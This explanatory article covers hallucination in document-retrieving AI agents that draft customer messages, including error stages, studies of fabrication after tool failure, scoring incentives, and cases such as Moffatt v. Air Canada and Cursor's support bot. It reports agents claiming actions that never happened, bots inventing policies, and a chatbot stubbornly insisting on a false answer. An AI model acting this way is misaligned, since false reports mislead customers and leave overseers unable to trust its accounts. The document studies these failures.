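# Hallucination in AI agents that retrieve documents and draft customer or business messages

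## How a drafting agent uses documents, and where unsupported claims enter

Hallucination is when a language model states unsupported or false content as fact. Language models write by predicting likely next words, so a made-up refund rule can read as fluently as a real one. This has become a practical problem for companies, which now use them to answer customers' emails, summarise cases and write reports for clients, sometimes without anyone reading the text before it is sent.

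The usual remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model along with the question. A company's collection, called its knowledge base, holds policies, help articles and records. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps, such as searching, calling software tools and writing a reply. Models still make errors when they are given documents. A claim is grounded if the documents given to the model support it, and unsupported if they do not, even if the claim is true.

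### One email, step by step

*Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer*, an article by Shanmugam and Deb on the engineering blog of the software company Salesforce, gives an invented example of a customer who writes to a shop to ask whether she can return a broken washing machine. The shop's general policy allows returns for 90 days, but she bought the machine earlier than that, say 100 days ago. However, the product catalogue lists her model, the WM-500, as a major appliance with a 120-day window. A separate exceptions page limits the longer window to purchases over $500 by Gold or Platinum members. She paid $899 and is a Gold member, so the right answer is yes.

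Before a customer emails a shop, software splits the shop's documents into chunks, often about a paragraph long. It turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores the result as an index. A search turns the customer's question into numbers in the same way and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest. Many systems then run a second model, a reranker, which scores those chunks again and keeps only the best few. The selected chunks go into the prompt, the text that the drafting model reads before it writes.

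Plain RAG does this once. *SoK*, a survey of agentic retrieval (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a weakness because the search runs before any reasoning begins and the model cannot go back for what is missing. An agent works in a loop. At each turn it searches, reasons, calls a tool or stops, and it adds any result to a working memory that it uses to write the final message. In the washing machine example, it might search for "return window", look up the order, search again, book a courier, then draft and send the reply.

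Errors can enter at every one of these steps.

| Step | Error | In the washing machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and indexing | A missing or outdated document | The index lacks the exceptions page, or holds last year's |
| Searching | The wrong passage | The search returns repair advice for washing machines |
| Filling the prompt | Conflicting passages | One page gives 90 days, another 120 |
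| Writing | A misread condition | The reply offers 120 days to every member |
| Writing | A detail added from the model's training | The reply mentions a restocking fee that other shops charge |
| Continuing the loop | An early mistake reused later | The agent notes "not a major appliance" and never looks for the longer window |
| Acting with tools | A report of an action that never happened | "I have booked a courier for Tuesday" |

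No later step corrects the first of these. If the shop changed its policy last month and the old page is still in the index, the agent can quote that page accurately. The search can also miss a document that is in the index because of how the software split it into chunks. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a typical pipeline and sorted its wrong answers into 16 types. One question asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred to the Philippines only as "the country", so the search ranked it low and the model answered from vaguer material. An exceptions page whose second paragraph begins "This extension applies only to" would have the same problem.

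Irrelevant passages can lead an agent to make unsupported claims when they look relevant. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, the system built by Leung and colleagues answered "The New York Stock Exchange". The documents did not name an exchange, but some irrelevant chunks mentioned New York. Retrieving more text only partly solves this problem. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes between failing to find the evidence, failing to fit it into the prompt, and failing to use it once it is there. It suggests that retrieving more text can make the search more complete but the writing harder.

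*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ranks conflicting evidence as the most dangerous kind, ahead of insufficient evidence, because models tend to pick a side and write confidently when passages conflict. Telling the model to abstain (to say that the answer is not known or not in the documents) may not help much in these cases. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites tests by Setiawan (2026) on small models in which that instruction worked well when evidence was missing but failed when the evidence was misleading.

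When the model then writes the draft, a common error is to claim that something doesn't exist or didn't happen because the passages don't mention it. One question in the collection used by Leung and colleagues was how much a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing. A support agent makes the same error when it finds no exception in its passages and writes "there are no exceptions".

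It is uncertain how many errors each stage causes. The system got 832 of 3,108 English questions wrong. A language model acting as a judge traced 239 of those errors to splitting, 262 to searching, 59 to reranking and 272 to writing. Human annotators reviewed 377 of the wrong answers and agreed with the judge on the stage only 57.8% of the time. They attributed a larger share of errors to searching (161 of 377) and a smaller share to writing (93). By their count, about three in four errors began before the writing stage, but they had been told to name the earliest stage at fault, which raises that share.

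Only 34 of the 832 errors were classed as fabricated content, and Leung and colleagues conclude that hallucination is relatively rare in RAG. That holds if hallucination means only fabricated content, but another 178 errors were misreadings of passages the model had been given, and many of those would also put an unsupported claim in a message to a customer. Better document splitting and a wider search later cut the total to 534 errors, but writing errors changed little, from 272 to 288.

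### Errors that come with tools

An agent also reads from live systems, which can appear to work while returning nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025, on 688 questions. Each question required a value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a stock count, and every tool was rigged to return nothing usable. When the tool reported an error, the model never misreported the situation. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, the model misreported in 45.3% of cases, either by presenting a value or by inventing a policy against giving one. Outdated or expired results under a success message led to misreporting in 18.6% of cases, and empty results in 8.1%. Smaller models did worse, so the strongest current models may well do better, but the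 important finding for design is that the model reliably reported explicit errors while often missing failures it had to infer.

Mistakes made early in the loop tend to last. In Mishra and colleagues' formal description, the agent adds intermediate conclusions to its working memory just as it adds retrieved passages, and later steps build on both. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a Pay button and reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through, although the tool's output contained no such message. The agent then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had also never seen.

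Reports of actions that never happened are a separate kind of unsupported claim. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, calls them state false reports and gives the example of an agent that tells the user an email went out when the email tool returned a sending failure. They seem to be common. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures reported by users, 10.3% of the reports involved an agent misstating what it had done, compared with 0.8% for false references. These figures may not reflect how often each failure occurs, because people who post about failures are not a random sample and a false reference is easier to overlook than a file that never changed. Checking a draft against the knowledge base will not catch a false statement such as "I have booked a courier for Tuesday", which can only be checked against the courier system's log.

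### Why the model guesses

In many of these cases, the agent could have honestly replied that the documents did not contain the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often fail to do this, in a two-part argument that addresses each stage of training in turn.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can double as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. The rate at which the model generates errors then obeys

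error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is also small. That leaves the misclassification rate, which is high for facts that follow no pattern, because a false birthday looks no different from a true one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all of that text is true. A shop's return window seems to be the same sort of fact, since it can't be worked out from general knowledge.

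Later training ought to teach the model to admit ignorance, but on this account it does so poorly because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive only when p exceeds t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and does better to abstain.

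"Why Language Models Hallucinate" accepts that retrieval reduces hallucination, but argues that benchmark scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer. A support team can create the same incentive by rating its AI agent on the share of emails closed without human help.

There is some evidence that scoring matters in practice. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the safer version would have scored lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, a version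 of the safeguard raised the scores of all four models tested, at every penalty for wrong answers. Human raters may also encourage models to sound confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and their preferences steer later training.

The main objection is that better incentives help only if the model can identify which of its answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that it can. They distinguish calibration, which is whether confidence matches accuracy, from discrimination, which is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. In their simulation of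 a well-calibrated model with discrimination close to the average in published studies, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With discrimination at the top of the reported range, the loss was still about 28%. Few companies would accept such losses. The researcher Wei Xing, quoted in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, expects users to abandon a chatbot that admits ignorance 30% of the time, but he offers no measurement there to support his prediction.

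Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the architecture of these models contains no record of what the model knows, so no scoring rule can teach it when to abstain, and only an outside check on the facts can work. The *Nature* experiment gives some evidence against this, since the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But Kalai and colleagues have not shown that incentives are the main cause of hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that they name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes and do not separate the two by experiment.

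The objection has less force for an agent with documents, because the figures from Yona and colleagues concern answers from memory. It is easier to tell whether a page contains a return window than whether a remembered birthday is right. *Knowing Before Answering* reports that a simple classifier, reading the internal activity of 16 models before they answered, could tell sufficient, insufficient and contradictory passages apart with an accuracy of up to 0.91. So the model's internal activity often shows whether the passages are sufficient, but the model answers even when they aren't. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes 12 fairly small models that were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions.

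Sometimes a change to the instructions prevents most of the errors. Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction that made the model write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and misreporting fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they read includes instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Much of the guessing in that experiment seems to have happened because the model wasn't given an alternative. Real emails are more complicated because a customer may ask three questions when the documents cover only two. The reply should then answer those two and abstain on the third.

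### Grounded and still wrong

The missing exception for the washing machine is harder for the model to detect than a blanked-out value, because it leaves no visible gap. Suppose the agent finds only the general policy and the purchase record and writes: "Our policy allows returns within 90 days. You bought your machine 100 days ago, so we are unable to accept it." The documents support both the 90-day limit and the purchase date, and the refusal follows from them, but the exception entitled the customer to return the machine.

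The search missed the exception because the passages that would have changed the answer hardly resemble her question. She wrote about a broken washing machine, and those passages are about product classes and membership tiers. Shanmugam and Deb propose storing the links between such facts in a graph, so that the agent can follow them from the WM-500 to "major appliance", then to the extended window, then to the two conditions it must check. They add that a graph without the membership rule would produce the opposite mistake, because the agent could not tell an eligible Gold member from a customer who does not qualify. Their article describes a product under development and gives no error rates.

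Other claims are unsupported but happen to be true. A model with only the general policy in its prompt might correctly write that large appliances have 120 days because its training data included other shops' pages. An automatic check that compares the draft with the retrieved passages would flag this true sentence but pass the wrongful refusal.

### Counting errors

Studies mainly report hallucination rates per claim or per response, and the choice can change the number tenfold. The claim-level rate is the share of individual claims that are unsupported. RAGAS, a widely used measure, reports the complement, which *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes as the share of a response's statements that the context supports. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one unsupported claim. Kalai and colleagues similarly treat a response with one or more falsehoods as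 an error, though they grant that degrees of error would be natural for longer texts.

If a message makes 12 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 12 are supported is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. About 11% of such messages would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim. At the same rate, about 63% of 100-claim reports would contain at least one. For 99% of the 12-claim messages to have no unsupported claims, the rate per claim would have to fall to about one in 1,200.

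Errors are rarely independent. One misread passage can cause four bad sentences in the same message, so the same number of bad claims affects fewer messages. With 12 claims per message and a claim-level rate of 1%, the response-level rate could be anywhere from 1%, if every affected message had all 12 claims wrong, to 12%, if no message had more than one wrong. A company deciding whether to send drafts unread needs the response-level rate, because one false promise is enough to cause trouble. Someone editing drafts may care more about how many claims need fixing. Neither rate counts the wrongful refusal as an error.

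Checking each claim against the passages by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the passages, the draft and a set of definitions, and returns a label. It can make errors that a headline rate doesn't show. In the study by Leung and colleagues, people confirmed 377 (92.9%) of 406 answers that the judge had marked as wrong. That figure covers only answers the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

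A judge also needs the right evidence. Some of Sethi and colleagues' questions called for values outside a tool's stated purpose, so declining on those grounds was truthful. The judge still marked such refusals as dishonest, and a human annotator upheld none of the ten such verdicts in the sample. The researchers excluded all 336 of these questions from their main results.

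## Air Canada's chatbot: a misstated refund rule and who is liable for it

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, C$812.02 because the chatbot on its website had misstated a refund rule. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), contains no evidence that a language model hallucinated, although the case is now a standard example of what an AI hallucination can cost a company.

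### One click apart

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada had written that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

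Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way. No evidence showed whether they discussed late claims. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Months of emails followed. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, an Air Canada representative admitted it contained "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

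Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **A duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. **An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.** The chatbot had offered late claims that the airline did not accept.
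3. **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt trusted the chatbot and had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The idea of a separate entity comes from his summary of the argument, though retellings often attribute it to the airline. He considered the chatbot part of Air Canada's website and held the company responsible for everything on the site.

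The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers. It described those terms but did not submit them as evidence, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence.

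Moffatt had asked for $880. Rivers added taxes and charges to the reduced fares and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The component prices in the decision add up to a loss of $670.88, but two $10 addition errors reduced the damages to $650.88.

### What the case leaves open

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers could define it only in general terms, as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the 90-day rule as "fabricated" and presents the case as an example of AI filling a gap with something plausible. That may be right, but the conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service chatbots returned answers that staff had written in advance. An employee could have written the 90-day sentence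 or copied it from an older policy. If the chatbot did retrieve documents, it could have accurately quoted an outdated page.

The decision establishes that two of the company's sources conflicted and that the tribunal did not expect the customer to cross-check them. Rivers did not need to know where the error came from to decide the case. An automatic check of the chatbot's reply against the bereavement page would have flagged the error. A check against an outdated page with the old rule would have passed the reply, and the airline's position before the tribunal would have been the same.

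The case is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions, without an oral hearing. An employee rather than a lawyer appears to have argued for the airline. Rivers did not have to decide what happens when a company submits its terms as evidence and they give the published tariff priority over anything a chatbot writes. Rivers also explained the finding of negligence briefly, without discussing how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot.

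### Three later rulings

Courts in the United States, China and Germany have since ruled on false statements by AI systems, with mixed results.

| Ruling | Who ran the system | Who complained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, British Columbia, February 2024 | An airline, for its own customers | A customer who relied on the answer | The airline had to pay damages |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | The provider of a general chatbot | A radio host whom the answer linked to embezzlement | The claim failed |
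| Hangzhou Internet Court, January 2026 | The provider of a general chatbot | A user who received a false answer and a promise of money | The claim failed |
| Munich Regional Court I, May 2026 | A search engine company | Two publishers whom the answer linked to scams | The court barred the company from repeating most of the claims |

The Munich ruling is the most relevant to retrieval because the model had source passages, but they did not support what it wrote. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from search results and that appear above the ordinary links. In January 2026, a search for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, linked it to other companies and to "subscription traps",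 and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the companies named in the overview.

German courts usually treat a search engine as an intermediary for other people's content, which has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I declined to extend that protection to Google's overviews (LG München I, 2026). It held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they answered the query in their own words and structure and, above all, because they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The judges added that Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. They also found that treating Google only as an intermediary would leave a gap in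 protection, because the publishers could not sue the websites for claims the websites had never made.

The court ordered Google not to repeat the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not have to assess how careful Google had been, and damages were not at issue. Google objected that the overview had since changed, but the court replied that the system might generate the old claims again. The publishers lost on two points, including a claim that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true.

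The order is preliminary, and Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Other German courts have been more favourable to Google on different facts. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* recounts that a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim over AI texts that pointed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the Berlin judges saw those texts as a search format rather than Google's own advertising, partly because each statement linked to a matching search result. The Berlin and Munich rulings are compatible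 because trademark and defamation law apply different tests, but in both cases it mattered whether the text went beyond its sources.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case, the chatbot had no document to work from. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, and produced a summary only after further queries. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights foundation. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was untrue, and never published it.

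The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had admitted that he suffered no actual damages. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a system known to hallucinate. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the court's answer that this would amount to strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for any error however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, a review of the case (Tedone, July 2026), does not mention an appeal.

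The Chinese case began in June 2025, when a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university and it invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted it was right. It offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The chatbot admitted the mistake only when he presented official admissions documents, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. Liang then sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

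The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot express an intention to be bound, and that the developer had not authorised it to make such promises. It also classed the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* explains that users must therefore prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused concrete harm. Liang had not shown such harm. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG notes that the judgment is final. The firm describes recent Chinese rulings as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy.

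The Hangzhou reasoning on promises conflicts less with *Moffatt* than the results suggest. Rivers held the airline liable for carelessly misinforming a customer, without holding that the chatbot had made a binding offer. The airline owed the resulting loss, which was roughly the refund the chatbot had described. A company could therefore owe money for a false statement about refunds even if its agent has no power to make a contract. A shop that has given its agent the tools to issue refunds would also find it harder to argue that the agent lacked authority.

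### A company's own chatbot and a general one

Of the four defendants, only Air Canada had used a chatbot to answer its own customers' questions about its own rules. Its duty of care came from its commercial relationship with those customers. The airline could also know the right answer, because it had written the policy. OpenAI had no comparable way to verify the summary Riehl received, because the lawsuit was filed after the cutoff date of the model he used.

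This difference may explain why the two decisions treat negligence so differently. Walters lost partly because he could not specify what a careful provider would have done. Moffatt offered no evidence of this either, but in that case the airline had missed a fairly obvious precaution, which was to compare the chatbot's answer with its own page.

Providers of general AI tools can be liable for what those tools write, just as companies can be for their own chatbots. Google lost a case in Munich over a general tool, even though it had no contract with the publishers. One of the court's reasons was that Google could compare the text with its sources. That reason applies even more strongly to a company whose agent writes from its own knowledge base, because the company chooses the documents and can correct them.

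The remedy sought also matters, because Walters and Liang had to prove fault to get damages, while the publishers sought an order to stop, for which fault was irrelevant. Moffatt's loss was easy to prove because it was the difference between two fares. Many wrong answers from a support agent cause losses that are similarly easy to calculate, such as those from a refund, a fee or a missed deadline. None of the four rulings decides whether a company that has to pay its customer can recover the money from the firm that supplied its model.

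### Disclaimers and links as defences

*Walters* offers the best support for disclaimers, but several other facts helped OpenAI in that case. The commentary from AEI, an American think tank, quotes the judge's observation that ChatGPT had warned Riehl in the same conversation that it could not open his link and had no information about the period in question. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he did not believe the accusation. The judge asked what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood, and a customer asking an airline about its own fares is in a very different position.

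Goldman points out that defamation lawsuits like this one would be pointless if disclaimers alone were enough to defeat them, but he also thinks this case was too weak to show much about how courts will treat stronger ones. Tedone expects that as people rely more on AI output, it will become harder to defend the assumption that readers won't take it as fact.

In Munich, Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court gave no weight to the further information available behind a three-dot menu. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and checked every link. A company with a support agent faces the same difficulty, since customers use the agent to avoid searching the help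 pages themselves.

The *Moffatt* decision mentions no disclaimer, so it is uncertain how one would have affected the outcome. It would probably have affected whether the customer's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. A specific instruction next to the answer, such as "check the bereavement page before you book", seems more likely to help the airline than a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Even then, Rivers's question of why the customer should do the checking would remain. Labelling the text as AI-written would not have settled any of these cases, because the readers, unlike those of Cursor's support email, could already tell that software had produced it.

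The argument that users can check the sources failed both times a company relied on it. Air Canada's link was inside the misleading answer, and Google's links were attached to the overview. The Munich court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside gives the truth. Google repeated the argument after the ruling, saying in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that people can "dig deeper and verify".

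By contrast, in the cases that OpenAI and the Chinese developer won, the readers had checked what they were told. Riehl had investigated the accusation before acting on it, and Liang had found the official documents himself. A link can prevent harm if the customer follows it, but these rulings give little support to the idea that it shifts responsibility to a customer who doesn't.

A company's response to a complaint can also affect its liability. The Munich judges did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court held that Google should have compared the overview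 with its sources once it was notified, and that it had not.

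## Cursor's support email: an invented policy where the documents had no answer

Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a correct rule that the airline had published. In April 2025, by contrast, a customer asked the start-up Anysphere a question that its documents probably did not cover.

Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI coding assistant. A fault began logging users out when they switched computers. One user wrote to support and received an email from "Sam", an AI bot. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule.

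The customer posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News. According to dev.ua, readers took the email as official confirmation of a policy change. The change mattered because many developers work on several machines. b.j4.lc's *Amazing things are happening with “vibe” coders* (2025) quotes the original poster, who had cancelled, as saying their workplace was "purging it completely". Several others also announced cancellations, though nobody has published a count. About three hours later, Cursor replied on Reddit that the policy did not exist and blamed "a front-line AI support bot".

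Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report from The Register, gives a race condition as the likely cause of the logouts. A race condition is a bug in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish, and this one created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, apologised, said the company had refunded the customer, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

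### Why a policy was a likely thing to write

Truell called AI-assisted replies "the first filter for email support". Little else about the bot is public. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* lists the developer of the bot's language model as unknown, and Anysphere did not respond to the journalist Sharon Goldman's request for comment for *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025). There is no public account of whether the bot searched a knowledge base, what instructions it had, or whether employees could see its replies before they went out. We can't conclude from the incident that retrieval failed, because the bot may not have used retrieval.

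The Cursor case suggests how an agent with documents could make the same mistake. The customer asked why something was happening, but help pages describe how a product is supposed to work and rarely cover a fault that engineers haven't found yet. A search would still return something, probably pages about logins and account security. Many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, often for security reasons, so a device policy is a plausible way to complete the reply. Training that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe, would make the model more likely to write such a policy than to answer "I don't know."

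An invented explanation can also hide the bug. A customer who hears that the logouts are intentional has no reason to send more details, and a support team that marks the email as resolved may not report the problem to the engineers.

### Do the passages contain an answer?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation by separating questions whose passages held enough information from those whose passages did not. It defines passages as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in them. The answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, and the passages must supply every step of the reasoning. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is therefore insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. Inconclusive or contradictory passages are also insufficient.

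A company could use this definition on live emails, because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But an outdated refund page counts as sufficient because it contains a plausible answer, even though that answer is wrong.

To automate the labelling, Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a question, its passages and one worked example. They prompted it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including any hidden assumptions, and to work through them before deciding. Its labels matched human labels for 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They then used the human labels to compare how five models responded.

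| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient passages | Wrong answers, insufficient passages | Abstentions, insufficient passages | Right answers, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

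Claude 3.5 Sonnet best fits the explanation suggested for Cursor, because it was rarely wrong when the passages contained enough information to answer the question and wrong more than a third of the time when they didn't. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong about as often in both cases. Only 52 of the questions had insufficient passages, so each answer changes a figure in the last three columns by about two percentage points.

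On three larger sets of questions, models answered 35–62% correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and for others the model supplied the missing information from its training. An agent that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose those correct answers. The loss would probably be smaller for a support desk, since a model can't have learned an unpublished return policy or the cause of a new bug in training.

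Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. To measure confidence in commercial models, they prompted for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then used both the label and the confidence to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The system abstained when the predicted risk passed a chosen threshold, which determines how many questions it answers.

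Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, instead of using confidence alone, raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The gain was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not help Gemma on another dataset. The improvement is useful, but many wrong answers remain.

Training a model to abstain worked worse. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the passages were insufficient. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. This may be because the other 1,600 examples taught it to answer.

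### Newer tests with missing evidence

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 mostly newer models in *DeclineCraft*, on a problem much like Cursor's, where the world had changed since the documents were written. They built a search index from the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, then wrote 300 questions about things added to the game later. Another 700 questions had answers in the index.

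One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The old pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Another, working without documents, invented a value of 8 points. A third answered that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and therefore gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and do not count it as abstention, because the model had no evidence that the item didn't exist. Telling a customer that a fault is "expected behavior" is a similar mistake, because it rejects, without evidence, the customer's belief that something is broken.

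Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without documents and 56.4% after one search. When the model could search up to twice more if it judged the passages insufficient, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

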